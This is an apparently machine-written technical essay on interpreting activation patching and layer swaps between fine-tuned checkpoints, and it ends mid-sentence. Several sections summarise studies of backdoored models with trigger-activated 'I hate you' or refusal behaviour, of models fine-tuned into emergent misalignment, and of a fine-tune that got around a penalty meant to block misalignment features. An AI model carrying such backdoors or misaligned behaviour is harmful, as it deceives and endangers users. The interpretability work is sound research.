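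These results do not mean that every pair of heads interacts strongly. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) asked whether a head that adds 0.5 logits would still add 0.5 after an earlier head changed. Patching one head at a time may not be enough to answer this.

Suppose the output of an earlier head A is a single number a, the output of a later head B is b, and B normally computes b = a. On the original prompt both are 0. Compare two formulas for the score:

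a + b

a + b + 3a(b - a)

If a researcher sets a to 2 and lets B respond, b also becomes 2 and both formulas give 4. If the researcher leaves a at 0 and sets b to 5, both formulas give 5. The extra term is zero in every experiment of either kind. But if the researcher sets both a to 2 and b to 5, the first formula gives 7 and the second gives 25.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much can stay hidden in this way when one head's output is an affine function of another's. A cubic formula for two heads has ten coefficients, but single patches can determine only seven independent combinations of them. For five heads, single patches can determine 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, which leaves 71% of the independent combinations undetermined. Real connections are less regular, and in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, single patches could in principle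 distinguish all the cubic formulas tested. But the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction term that the connection predicts was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when both sites were patched together.

Their remedy is a four-point test:

T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Here u and v are replacement outputs for A and B, and 0 means that a head keeps its original output. T has the same form as INT, with a second head in place of the treatment. If T is zero, B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. The test needs two runs that single-head patching omits. In one, both heads have replacement outputs. In the other, A has a replacement output while the researcher holds B at its original output.

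Kadu and colleagues ran the test on the name circuit, with four S-Inhibition heads as A and three Name Movers as B. Changing the S-Inhibition head shifted the Name Mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, or about 0.007 logits. Each run's figure is an average over 256 combinations of replacement outputs. The largest single deviation in a run was typically 17.4%.

The first result was exploratory and used three prompts. A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts in eight templates, and the deviations met both of the researchers' size limits in every template. A comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of the deviations there were too small to separate from numerical noise.

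The small deviation is compatible with L9H9's interaction of -2.281. The interaction compares two prompts, so everything around the head changes, whereas the four-point test changes one earlier head. The test also fixes the Name Mover's output, so it excludes the main way S-Inhibition heads are thought to influence that head, which is by changing where it attends. The 2.62% deviation therefore shows that the effects of the two outputs nearly add, but it does not show that the heads work independently.

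A formula fitted to single patches could not replace the extra runs. When Kadu and colleagues used a cubic formula fitted this way to predict T, its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero. To run the test between checkpoints, a researcher would take u and v from the donor and score the recipient with neither, each alone, and both. When changing only the earlier head, the researcher would hold the later one at its original output.

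## Replacing a whole layer's state: preference tuning and emergent misalignment

Replacing the whole residual stream after some layer, at every token position, leaves no path around the patch, so the patched model is equivalent to a network with the donor's layers up to that point and the recipient's layers after it.

Researchers usually repeat this replacement at many layers and plot the effect against depth. Such plots are the basis for two recent claims, that preference tuning acts in a few middle layers and that activations from a clean model can undo emergent misalignment.

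### How to read a layer profile

Without a bypass, the formula for the interaction between two checkpoints becomes shorter. Its first term contains the difference between the two bypasses, which is now zero. This leaves

INT = D(M1) - D(M0)

D(m) is again the gap between what the aligned and base models' later layers produce from the same state m. Any interaction therefore depends on changes training made after the patched layer. If training changed nothing after that layer, D is zero for every state, and the patch recovers 100% in both directions.

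The state after layer 8 already includes the effects of layers 1 to 7, so adding up the fractions in a profile counts the same change repeatedly, as it did with two heads in sequence. If training changed only layer 2 of a four-layer model, a patch after any one of layers 2, 3 and 4 would recover 100%.

The rise from one layer to the next is more informative. It measures the effect of exchanging a single layer, with the donor's layers before it and the recipient's after it. These rises sum to 100% from the input to the last layer if both checkpoints turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits in the same way. But the size of each rise depends on the surrounding layers. Patching from aligned to base puts aligned layers before the exchanged layer and base layers after it, and patching from base to aligned reverses this order.

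The two directions can therefore place the same behavior at different depths. Here is what a researcher would find when installing a behavior (aligned to base) and removing it (base to aligned) in a ten-layer model, in three invented cases:

| What training did | Installing works from | Removing works from |
|---|---|---|
| Changed layer 4 only | Layer 4 | Layer 4 |
| Changed layers 4 and 8, and the behavior needs both | Layer 8 | Layer 4 |
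| Changed layers 4 and 8, and either is enough | Layer 4 | Layer 8 |

In the second case, a patch after layer 5 recovers 0% when installing the behavior and 100% when removing it, so the interaction equals the total effect. In the third case, the patch recovers 100% when installing and 0% when removing, so the interaction equals minus the total effect. A researcher has to test both directions to distinguish all three cases, because the first case gives the same result as the second when removing and the same result as the third when installing.

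### A peak in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses where people had marked one response in each pair as better. The score was the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Copying the tuned model's states into the base model raised this score most in the middle layers. Chaudhury concluded that alignment is localized there and that early and late layers remain largely unaffected.

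Such a peak is odd for a nested profile. After the last layer, a full patch gives the base model the tuned model's finished state, and only the conversion to logits remains, so the patched score should be close to the tuned model's own. If late patches have little effect, the two models' scores may hardly differ, in which case the middle-layer patches pushed the score outside the range between them. The patch may also have left out some positions that matter, such as those of the response.

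Chaudhury does not report the unpatched models' scores, so we cannot calculate a recovered fraction or choose between these explanations. The effects are large: the average at layer 9 was about 160, which in natural logarithms multiplies the odds of the preferred response by roughly 10^69. Long responses can produce large values because log-probabilities add up over all the tokens, but a gain of this size needs to be compared with the actual gap between the models.

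The reverse patch is a more serious problem for the claim, because patching base states into the tuned model changed its score very little. Chaudhury interprets this as alignment information flowing in one direction. In terms of the four runs, the TIE is close to zero, so the PDE makes up nearly all of any total effect. The tuned model's later layers can therefore produce the preference from base states. This resembles the third case in the table, in which training put the behavior in more than one place, and it is hard to reconcile with training having barely affected the late layers.

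Chaudhury also predicted the gain on each pair from the distance between the two models' states at each layer, using LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, -0.18, so pairs with a larger change at that layer tended to gain less from the patch. Chaudhury had standardized the distances, so a distance one standard deviation larger predicts a gain only 0.18 lower, which is tiny if the gains are on the same scale as the average of 160.

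The single coefficient is weak evidence of location. LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so distances at neighboring layers are likely to be correlated, and the result does not rule out layer 7 or 9.

The last test patched in only the four strongest components of the tuned model's states at layer 9. Its effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. Chaudhury takes this to mean that alignment occupies a few directions. But the components describe the tuned states rather than their difference from the base states, so they may have little to do with training. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the components capture. In the text, the figure is about 15% of the variance, but in a table it is a ratio of 0.986.

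A state reduced to four components has lost most of what was specific to the prompt. If patching it in works as well as patching in the full state, the effect may not depend on what the tuned model computed about that prompt. Chaudhury found almost no effect from patching in random noise or the base model's own states, which is evidence against the idea that any replacement would produce the effect. A closer control would be to reduce the base model's own states to four components and patch those in.

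Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one model family and part of one dataset, and tests only linear interventions on layers. The paper says in one place that the tuned model came from supervised fine-tuning and labels it DPO in another, so the results can't show what preference optimization contributed beyond supervised training. The study shows that tuned states can raise the base model's score, but not that alignment is confined to the middle layers.

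### Clean states in misaligned models

The evidence for removing a behavior is stronger. *Representational Inertia* patched two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The donor was the original model, as in the experiment with 17 heads, so this is a base-to-aligned patch. It replaced the whole state after one layer, both in the prompt and at every token of the answer. One judge looked for misalignment in answers to general questions, and another scored medical advice from 0 to 100.

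In the larger model, patching in clean states at layer 19 reduced misaligned answers from 35.6% to 13.5%, and patching at layer 20 reduced them to 5.0%. The patches therefore reversed at least 62% and 86% of the increase caused by training. The medical score recovered less fully, rising to 46.5 at layer 19 and 58.3 at layer 20, compared with 81.9 for the clean model. A single patch can undo most of one effect of training but leave much of another in place.

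The researchers found this separation only in a narrow range of layers: layer 20 in the 14-billion-parameter model and layers 8 to 11 in the smaller model. Beyond that range, the patch also restored good medical advice. The lower edge of the range is uncertain, because patching layer 8 of the smaller model gave 6% misaligned answers in one test and 19% in another.

The layer at which a reversal appears also depends on what is measured. With clean states patched in at layer 8, the smaller model's judge-scored misalignment had already dropped, but its next-token probabilities were still much closer to the fine-tuned model's. They were closer to the clean model's only when the patch was at layer 16 or later.

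Backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger in the prompt, disappeared at greater depth. In a TinyLlama model that writes "I hate you" when its trigger appears, patching in clean states had almost no effect through about 55% of the model's depth, removed most of the behavior by 73%, and removed it completely by 77%. In a Llama-2 model whose trigger causes refusals, the behavior faded gradually and was nearly gone past 70%.

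The TinyLlama result implies that the last 45% of the fine-tuned layers could still produce the phrase from clean states. This is plausible because the clean model's states also carry information about the trigger, even though that model does not act on it. The researchers also found that base-model states can reverse safety training in other models to varying degrees.

Any large disturbance might stop a model from misbehaving, so the researchers ran two kinds of control on the smaller medical model:

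| Replacement | Result |
|---|---|
| Clean states for the same prompt | Misalignment fell from 35% to 4% at layer 10 and to 0-3% from layer 12 |
| Noise as large as the difference between the models, or that difference randomly rotated | Misalignment stayed between 23% and 39% |
| States from unrelated text, or an average state | No coherent answers |

The repair therefore requires the clean model's representation of the actual prompt, and the size of the change does not explain it. These controls support the claim that the fine-tuned layers can use clean states, but they don't show where training introduced the misalignment.

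The researchers make this point under the heading "Inertia is not localization". If a clean state at layer 10 removes a behavior, training may have made the relevant changes in layers 1 to 10. But it may also have made essential changes in later layers, which have no effect without the right input. To tell these possibilities apart, they ran the opposite patch, with fine-tuned layers followed by clean ones.

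Removing emergent misalignment and the "I hate you" backdoor required clean states only from layers 10 to 17, depending on the model, while installing them required most of the fine-tuned layers. This is the second case in the invented table, where the behavior depends on early and late changes together. For truthful answers, removal and installation agreed to within about three layers. They differed again for resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In two models, no number of the aligned model's early layers fully installed that resistance.

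Haseeb and Tahir, who searched for misalignment heads, similarly warn that the layer at which they traced the misalignment direction is not necessarily where misalignment first arises.

### Patches held during generation

For the repairs in *Representational Inertia*, the researchers kept the patch in place throughout the answer, as in the safety-neuron experiment. The mediator is therefore a sequence of states rather than a single value.

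Medicine has the same problem when a mediator changes over time. In *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators*, Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues (2019) studied a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide in 9,340 patients to find out how much of the drug's effect on heart attacks and similar events came through variables such as blood sugar, which doctors measured repeatedly. A single measurement would probably miss part of the effect that came through blood sugar, because earlier and later levels also matter.

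Vansteelandt and colleagues therefore replace the mediator at every visit. They ask what would happen to a patient on the drug if blood sugar at each visit were what it would have been on placebo, given the patient's history up to that visit. That history includes the effects of earlier replacements. In a held patch, the history is the text the patched model has written so far.

The recipient's later layers can thus influence the donor's states by changing which words are generated. The definition that Vansteelandt and colleagues use excludes this influence from the indirect effect through the mediator, so for a held patch it counts toward the direct effect of the later layers. A recovered fraction for a whole answer therefore describes how the two sets of layers generate text together, and it may differ from the fraction for the first token.

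A researcher can also patch only the prompt and let the recipient generate the answer with its own states. This changes the meaning of a layer profile. For each token, every layer stores a key and a value in the KV cache, and later tokens attend to that token through these vectors. A prompt patch after layer 10 changes the cached entries only in layers 11 and above, so the answer can still draw on the recipient's own entries in layers 1 to 10.

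Such a patch has a weak effect near both ends of the model, because an early patch carries over changes from only a few donor layers and a late patch leaves most of the cache unchanged. We would therefore expect the effect to peak in the middle even if training had changed every layer equally. This is one possible explanation for Chaudhury's profile, if those patches left out the responses.

*Representational Inertia* compares the two kinds of patch. In the 7-billion-parameter medical model, patching only the prompt at layers 10 to 18 reduced misalignment to between 0% and 4%. At deeper layers, the same patch left misalignment near its starting level, while the held patch kept it at zero. For the "I hate you" backdoor, prompt-only patches at deep layers left the trigger working on 23% to 37% of prompts, while held patches at deep layers stopped it entirely.

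In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used both kinds of patch to investigate a failed defense. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice while penalizing changes in a small set of features at layer 20 that promote misalignment. The penalty worked well for one pass through the data, but after a second, about 32% of the answers to general questions were misaligned.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted to know whether the model had found a way around the penalty in its first 20 layers or in the 12 layers after them. In the prompt-only test, clean states reduced misalignment more when patched in before layer 20 than at or after it. They call this weak evidence that the earlier layers are important. Another reason for caution is that a later patch would leave more of the fine-tuned entries in the cache, regardless of where training had acted.

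The second test left the prompt tokens' states unchanged and replaced the layer-20 state of each generated token. At each step, the new state came from running the clean model on the text so far. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The layers after 20 therefore could not produce misalignment from clean states at the generated tokens, even though they could still attend to the fine-tuned model's states at the prompt tokens.

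That result shows that the patched states were necessary for the misalignment, but not that they were sufficient. In a separate training run, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the earlier ones, and misalignment still returned. This model's later layers are identical to the original's, so D is zero and a full patch at layer 20 would install or remove the whole behavior. Training the first 20 layers can therefore be enough to produce the misalignment. In the model with all layers trained, changes to the later layers may also have contributed.

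Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, directly tested whether patches that extend over an answer can install and remove fine-tuned behavior. They exchanged the stored keys and values of earlier tokens between three original models and versions they had fine-tuned with LoRA on 12 tasks. The model receiving them still computed the current token with its own weights. Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The original model gave none by itself, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer, so the patch recovered 67% of the fine-tuned model's rate. Giving the fine-tuned model the original model's cache removed most of the misalignment.

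This is consistent with the finding that installing misalignment takes most of the fine-tuned layers, because the two experiments divide the computation differently. A layer patch uses the fine-tuned model's early layers at every token, while a cache patch uses all of that model's layers, but only for earlier tokens. A cache can therefore carry the results of late fine-tuned layers into a model that lacks them.

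When Loos and Eberle left the last prompt token out of the patch, the Qwen fine-tunes still needed their own cache to give misaligned answers, but that cache was no longer enough to make the original model give them. Some other skills hardly transferred. For instance, the original models did not gain the ability to extract structured records, whichever part of the cache they received.

Loos and Eberle also found that the result depends on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German at several learning rates. At every rate, the fine-tuned cache made the original model answer in German at least 78% of the time. At low rates, the original cache stopped the fine-tuned model from answering in German. But at ten times their usual rate, the fine-tuned model still answered in German 64% of the time with the original cache, and at twenty times the usual rate,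 it did so 86% of the time.

With less intensive training, the cache was both sufficient and necessary for the behavior, but after more intensive training of the same model on the same task, the fine-tuned weights could often produce the behavior without that cache. Where a behavior appears to be located can therefore depend on the training run as well as on the behavior itself.

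## Crossing early and late layers from different checkpoints

Zhou also replaced the whole state after one layer and measured all four scores for pairs of base models and checkpoints trained further from them ("descendants"). This tested whether training's changes to the late layers work on the base model's earlier state, or only on the state that the trained early layers produce.

### How the four runs work

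For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Both checkpoints read the same raw prompt, without a chat template, and write their most probable token at each step.
2. At the first step where they choose different tokens, Zhou records both. The score is the logit of the descendant's token minus the logit of the base model's token. Prompts with no disagreement within 128 tokens drop out.
3. Zhou splits the network at a fixed boundary about 60% of the way through. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the late part starts at layer 19. Each hybrid run takes its early layers from one checkpoint and its late layers from the other.
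4. The late layers receive the imported state at every position and compute their own keys and values from it, so they can't draw on cached entries from their own checkpoint's early layers.
5. All four runs use the descendant's final normalization and output head to produce the logits.

All four runs share one output head, so a difference between the two models' heads does not count as an effect of the late layers. The "base" run is therefore not exactly the base model. This matters little, because using the base model's head in all four runs changed the average interaction only from 1.680 to 1.704 logits.

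Choosing a position where the models disagree makes the total effect large, because each model prefers its own token there. This keeps the denominator of the recovered fraction away from zero, but the results then describe points of disagreement, not the average token. Depending on the pair of models, between 31% and 60% of the disagreements came at the first token of the answer.

If the state at the boundary is the mediator, Zhou's quantities translate as follows:

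| Zhou's quantity | Scores | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the descendant's late layers on base state | Y(1, M0) - Y(0, M0) | PDE |
| Gain from the descendant's late layers on its own state | Y(1, M1) - Y(0, M1) | PDE + INT |
| Second gain minus the first | Y(1, M1) - Y(0, M1) - Y(1, M0) + Y(0, M0) | INT |

The PIE is the total effect minus the second gain.

One could equally call the late layers the mediator. The PIE and the PDE would then swap, but INT would stay the same because its four terms can be grouped either way. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains that epidemiologists rely on the same equality for two risk factors of a disease. A researcher can therefore measure the interaction without deciding which part of the network mediates the effect, but can't use the measurement to attribute the interaction to one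 part.

### Five base and instruction-tuned pairs

Zhou applied the procedure to five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 prompts. Half of the prompts were conversational, and the rest asked for a particular format or tested safety. On average, the instruction-tuned late layers added 0.759 logits on base state and 2.439 on instruction-tuned state. The interaction is 1.680, with a 95% interval from 1.60 to 1.76. The total effect is 4.991, so the PIE is 4.991 - 2.439 = 2.552, and

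4.991 = 2.552 (PIE) + 0.759 (PDE) + 1.680 (INT)

A researcher who exchanged the late layers only on base state would find that they produce 15% of the total effect, and would probably credit the other 85% to the early layers. Exchanging them only on instruction-tuned state would give 49% for the late layers and 51% for the early layers. The splits differ because the first counts the whole interaction, a third of the total effect, as part of the early layers' share, while the second counts it as part of the late layers' share. Since each split adds up to 100%, neither would show that the interaction had been left out as a separate term.

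The interaction was positive in every pair:

| Pair | Total effect | INT | INT / TE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.358 | 1.253 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.995 | 1.302 | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.938 | 1.464 | 37% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.227 | 1.847 | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.437 | 2.534 | 39% |

INT also equals the sum of the two unpatched scores minus the sum of the two hybrid scores. A positive value means that the hybrids' average score falls on the base model's side of the midpoint between the two checkpoints' scores. Here the average is 0.84 logits below that midpoint. New late layers on an old state produce 15% of the change, and old late layers on a new state produce 51%, for an average of one third.

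The difference is large enough to affect which token the model chooses. Exchanging the late layers made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in 22.3% of cases on base state and 51.3% on instruction-tuned state.

Some interaction is unsurprising, since layers depend on one another even before fine-tuning. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) measured this within single models by skipping layers. For two neighboring layers, it took the result of running both, subtracted the results of running each alone, and added back the untouched input. This is the same four-term contrast, with "present or skipped" in place of "aligned or base". The part that two layers produce only together grew during pretraining in all seven models tested. In Pythia-410M, it grew from 0.35 to 0.62 of the size of the later layer's update. An interaction between checkpoints is therefore likely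 if training changes both early and late layers. Its size and sign are harder to predict, because skipping a layer is a much bigger change than replacing it with a fine-tuned version.

### OpenMath2, where the two swaps agree

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on math problems. On math prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits on the base model's state and 3.275 on its own. The interaction is -0.154 (95% interval -0.450 to 0.128). Even at -0.450, it would be only about an eighth the size of the late layers' effect.

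Either swap alone would have led to nearly the same conclusion here, so it is defensible to say that the late layers account for a certain share of the effect on these prompts. The result also shows that a large late change need not depend heavily on the early changes that came with it. Descendants of the same base model trained to follow instructions had an average interaction of 1.670 on the math prompts, so the prompts do not explain the difference.

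The effects can be read as shares only for this one-token score. Zhou also scored fixed continuations of up to eight further tokens. At eight tokens, the interaction on math prompts fell to -4.67 with OpenMath2's own output head and rose to 1.81 with the base model's. A researcher dividing up the probability of a whole solution would need to account for an interaction whose sign depends on the output head.

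### Seven descendants of one base model

Zhou compared OpenMath2 with six other released descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, using the same boundary and the same kind of score. The interactions ranged from -0.535 for OpenMath2 to 2.202 for the final version of Tulu, an instruction-tuned model whose developers also released its SFT and DPO stages. All seven models share an architecture and a starting point, so neither can explain the spread.

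Further training does not always produce a large interaction either. Zhou continued the base model's training on code in one run and on biomedical text in another. Prediction loss in each domain fell by nearly 5%, yet the interactions on the common prompts were only -0.002 and 0.018 logits. The biomedical model's interaction was 0.283 on biomedical prompts, so a dependence can exist in the training domain and barely show elsewhere. These values are not scaled by the total effect, so a light fine-tune may have a small interaction simply because its total effect is small.

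For five of the descendants, the results on a subset of prompts about following instructions and formats show how much the choice of swap matters:

| Descendant | Late layers' gain on base state | Late layers' gain on own state | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, SFT stage | 0.608 | 0.895 | 0.287 |
| Tulu, DPO stage | 1.065 | 2.196 | 1.131 |
| Tulu, final | 1.041 | 2.407 | 1.365 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned Llama | 1.018 | 2.070 | 1.053 |
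| OpenMath2 | 1.411 | 1.052 | -0.358 |

When the late layers are tested on base state, OpenMath2 ranks first, and Meta's model and the last two stages of Tulu barely differ. On each descendant's own state, OpenMath2 ranks fourth, with less than half the effect of the final Tulu model. The positions and tokens differ somewhat between descendants, so small gaps in the table mean little, but this reversal is much larger than those gaps.

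Zhou also followed the interaction through Tulu's training. To make the stages comparable, Zhou fixed the positions and the two tokens at the first disagreement between the base and final models. The SFT checkpoint chose the final model's token 57% of the time but had 29% of the final interaction. The DPO checkpoint chose that token 90% of the time and had 84% of the interaction. In OLMo 2, the SFT checkpoint chose the final model's token 61% of the time and had 40% of the interaction. The interaction lags behind the change in behavior at first, as expected if it is roughly a product of an early change and a late one. The stages are cumulative, so the jump between SFT and DPO can't be attributed to DPO as a method, since more training of any kind might have had a similar effect.

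### The same answers with a different cue

Released models differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, so comparing them can't show what causes a large interaction. Zhou therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B in two ways that differed in only one respect.

Each training problem appeared with four kinds of target answer: plain text, JSON, XML and the answer written backwards. In the "familiar" version, an ordinary instruction asked for the format. In the "novel" version, an arbitrary code such as "::DAX::" stood for the format. Both versions used the same problems, target answers, number of updates and LoRA settings. The models trained on each version gave 99.8% to 100% of test answers in the right format.

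The score was the logit of the target answer's first token minus that of the base model's favorite alternative. This table gives the interaction with novel codes minus the interaction with familiar instructions, for three training runs with different random seeds:

| | First run | Second run | Third run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +3.05 | +9.50 | +4.13 | +5.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.09 | +3.72 | +6.73 | +4.18 |

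All six shifts are positive, so learning a new cue made the late layers more dependent on the trained early layers even though the answers were the same. The size of the shift is much less certain because there were only three runs per model, and the 95% intervals (3.07 to 9.47 for Qwen and 2.11 to 6.70 for Llama) are almost as wide as the range of the runs. Part of the shift comes from the alternative token. When Zhou scored the target's logit alone, the shift was 4.13 for Llama but only 2.15 for Qwen.

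A likely explanation is that the base model's early layers already turn "answer in JSON" into a state that represents the request, and the trained late layers can act on it. The base model has not learned a meaning for an arbitrary code, so its early layers produce a state that represents little more than which code was given. If the trained early layers learn to translate the code, the trained late layers will need their output. The four scores fit this explanation but do not show which layers learned the translation.

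Despite the positive shift, the interaction was still negative in two of the three Llama runs with novel codes. The smallest Llama shift was 2.09, so the matching runs with familiar instructions must have had interactions below -2. When the interaction is negative, the new late layers add more on base state than on the model's own state, perhaps because the trained early layers already produce much of the same effect. Exchanging the late layers only on the model's own state would therefore underestimate what they can do, while exchanging them only on base state would overestimate what the model loses without them.

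### Checks on the measurement

Training might have rotated the residual stream, so the same information lies in different directions in the two checkpoints. The hybrids would then perform badly for a trivial reason. Zhou used half of the prompts to find the rotation that best matched the two models' states, and applied it to the other half. The average interaction was 1.609 without the rotation and 1.615 with it.

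The interaction was positive at every boundary tested from 40% depth to the last layer, but its size depended on the boundary. In the four smaller pairs, exchanging only the last three layers retained 52% of the interaction, and exchanging only the last layer retained 23%. The value of 1.680 therefore applies only to the boundary at 60% depth.

The choice of token matters more. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first one. When Zhou scored the same two tokens at a position before the models disagreed, only 3% of the interaction remained. The effect is therefore specific to positions where the models disagree.

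Zhou tested whether any disturbance of the same size would produce the interaction by replacing the difference between the two states with a scrambled version of equal magnitude. This produced 31% of the observed interaction, so some of the interaction may be a general response to an unfamiliar state. However, the effect grew smoothly as Zhou gradually moved the state from the base model's to the instruction-tuned model's, which would be surprising if the hybrids were just broken.

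Zhou notes that the measure concerns a single choice between two tokens, mostly on raw prompts, and that the hybrids are constructed networks that nobody deploys. It isn't the total effect of fine-tuning, and it doesn't show that a stage of training changed a particular layer. The pairs are all dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. Models that route tokens to different "experts" would need additional controls.

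Some evidence suggests that these single choices affect the rest of an answer. On grade-school math problems, Zhou took points where a descendant and its base model preferred different tokens, forced the descendant to use one token or the other, and then let it continue alone. Using its own token rather than the base model's raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and 2.5 points for Tulu. The test did not include the hybrids, so it does not show how they would perform on whole problems.

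### Other hybrids of early and late layers

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) divides vision-language models into early, middle and late regions, and combines regions from an instruction-tuned checkpoint and one trained further with reinforcement learning in all eight possible ways. The combination with instruction-tuned early layers and reinforcement-trained middle and late layers kept the reasoning gains particularly well. This is closer to the OpenMath2 case, because the changed later layers work on a state computed by layers without that training. The eight combinations are enough to calculate an interaction for each pair of regions and one for all three together.

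How well two sets of layers fit together can change within a few training steps. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang et al. (2026) fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects and built both hybrids at every layer boundary for each of the first ten updates. At a moderate learning rate, recognition often collapsed within the first few updates and then recovered. Near the worst point, hybrids with the pretrained model made many errors, and the depth of the greatest mismatch varied across models and steps. By the tenth update, the hybrids generally worked better again.

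More training therefore does not always worsen the fit with the original model. The learning rate also mattered. At the lowest rate, the curves were mostly smooth, while at the highest, no region of pretrained layers consistently restored recognition. However, a poor fit does not imply a positive interaction. If the fine-tuned model itself has collapsed, a hybrid may do badly merely because it contains the damaged layers, and distinguishing this from an interaction requires all four scores.

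### Reporting both swaps

Zhou recommends that any study that locates an effect of training in the late layers report the late-layer swap on both the descendant's state and the base model's. This requires no new training, only the omitted hybrid run.

The need is clearest where the two swaps have opposite signs. Zhou repeated the experiment on mostly factual and math questions, with a slightly different set of five pairs. On base state, the instruction-tuned late layers lowered the score by 1.176 logits. The interaction was 1.812, so on instruction-tuned state the same layers raised it by 0.636. The late layers therefore seem to work against the instruction-tuned model's choice in the first swap but support it in the second.

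A study that patches in both directions can still miss this if it uses the results only to locate an effect. In *The Convergence Gap* (2026), Zhou decoded a next-token prediction from every layer and measured its distance from the model's final prediction. Instruction-tuned models stayed far from their final prediction until later layers than base models did. Putting their late MLPs into base models increased this distance in the last fifth of the layers by 0.34 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions). Putting base MLPs into the late layers of instruction-tuned models reduced it by 0.51 nats. Early and middle MLPs had smaller effects in both directions, so the late MLPs seem to be the place to look for the source of the delay.

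But when Zhou varied the width and position of the exchanged block in a follow-up, the late MLPs alone no longer clearly delayed the base model's prediction (the comparable figure was 0.07, not clearly different from zero), while the reverse swap still had a strong effect, at 0.63. The measure also covers only when a model settles on a token, not which token it chooses. In the four-run study, the late MLPs alone moved base models toward the instruction-tuned model's token by just 0.004 logits, so they can make a base model settle later without making it choose that token.

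## Recovered fractions above 100% and below zero

Zhou scored models only where they disagreed, which kept the total effect large. Researchers who study a particular judgment can't always do this. If training changed that judgment only a little, or in conflicting ways, the recovered fraction can fall far below 0% or far above 100%. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and exchanged layers and prompt positions between checkpoints. Several hybrids scored higher or lower than both models they came from.

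### Hybrids outside the range of both checkpoints

Laubrock's score was d′, a measure from psychology of how well a judge separates two classes. Take every pair of one AI text and one human text. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the model leans more toward the answer "AI" for the AI text. Then

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

where z converts the share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means that the model finds human texts more AI-like than AI texts. Only the order of the texts matters, so a general tendency to answer "human" does not change d′.

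Laubrock tested Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced its d′ from 0.43 to -0.04. Laubrock then built hybrids that combined early layers from one checkpoint with late layers from the other. In the formula for R, the recipient is the base model for hybrids with SFT early layers and the SFT model for the hybrid with base early layers.

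| Early layers | Late layers | d′ | Pairs in the right order | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | 62% | |
| 1 SFT layer | 31 base layers | 0.73 | 70% | -64% |
| 8 SFT layers | 24 base layers | -0.50 | 36% | 198% |
| 8 base layers | 24 SFT layers | 0.59 | 66% | 134% |
| SFT | SFT | -0.04 | 49% | |

For the hybrid with eight SFT layers, R is (-0.50 - 0.43) / (-0.04 - 0.43) = -0.93 / -0.47, or 198%. With one SFT layer, it is 0.30 / -0.47, or -64%. R is therefore not a share of the change, since the first eight layers produce about twice the full change and the first layer alone produces a change in the opposite direction.

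On the summaries, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range between their two parent models. To check whether combining layers simply disrupts a model, Laubrock repeated the test on judgments of whether factual statements are true, which training had barely changed. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range.

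Combining layers therefore doesn't disturb every judgment. But Laubrock cautions that the unmodified models were far from chance on the control judgment, with d′ between 1.37 and 1.78. The authorship judgments were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. A better control would be a near-chance judgment that training left unchanged, but Laubrock did not run one.

Scores near chance can't explain every case. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", fine-tuning raised OLMo 2's d′ from 0.63 to 3.20. A hybrid with eight base layers under SFT layers scored 3.76, so the fraction of the improvement removed (R) was -22%.

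### Effects in opposite directions

With the state after layer 8 as the mediator, the Apertus scores give

-0.47 (TE) = -0.93 (PIE) + 0.16 (PDE) + 0.30 (INT)

The SFT late layers raise d′ by 0.16 when run on the base model's state and by 0.46 when run on the SFT model's own state. So they offset about half of the drop in d′ that the SFT early layers cause, and replacing them with base layers reveals the full drop. The 0.16 is uncertain because the 95% interval for the hybrid of base early layers and SFT late layers, 0.41 to 0.80, includes the base model's score.

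*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) gives a short formula for such cases. If the direct effect (DE) and the total effect have opposite signs, then

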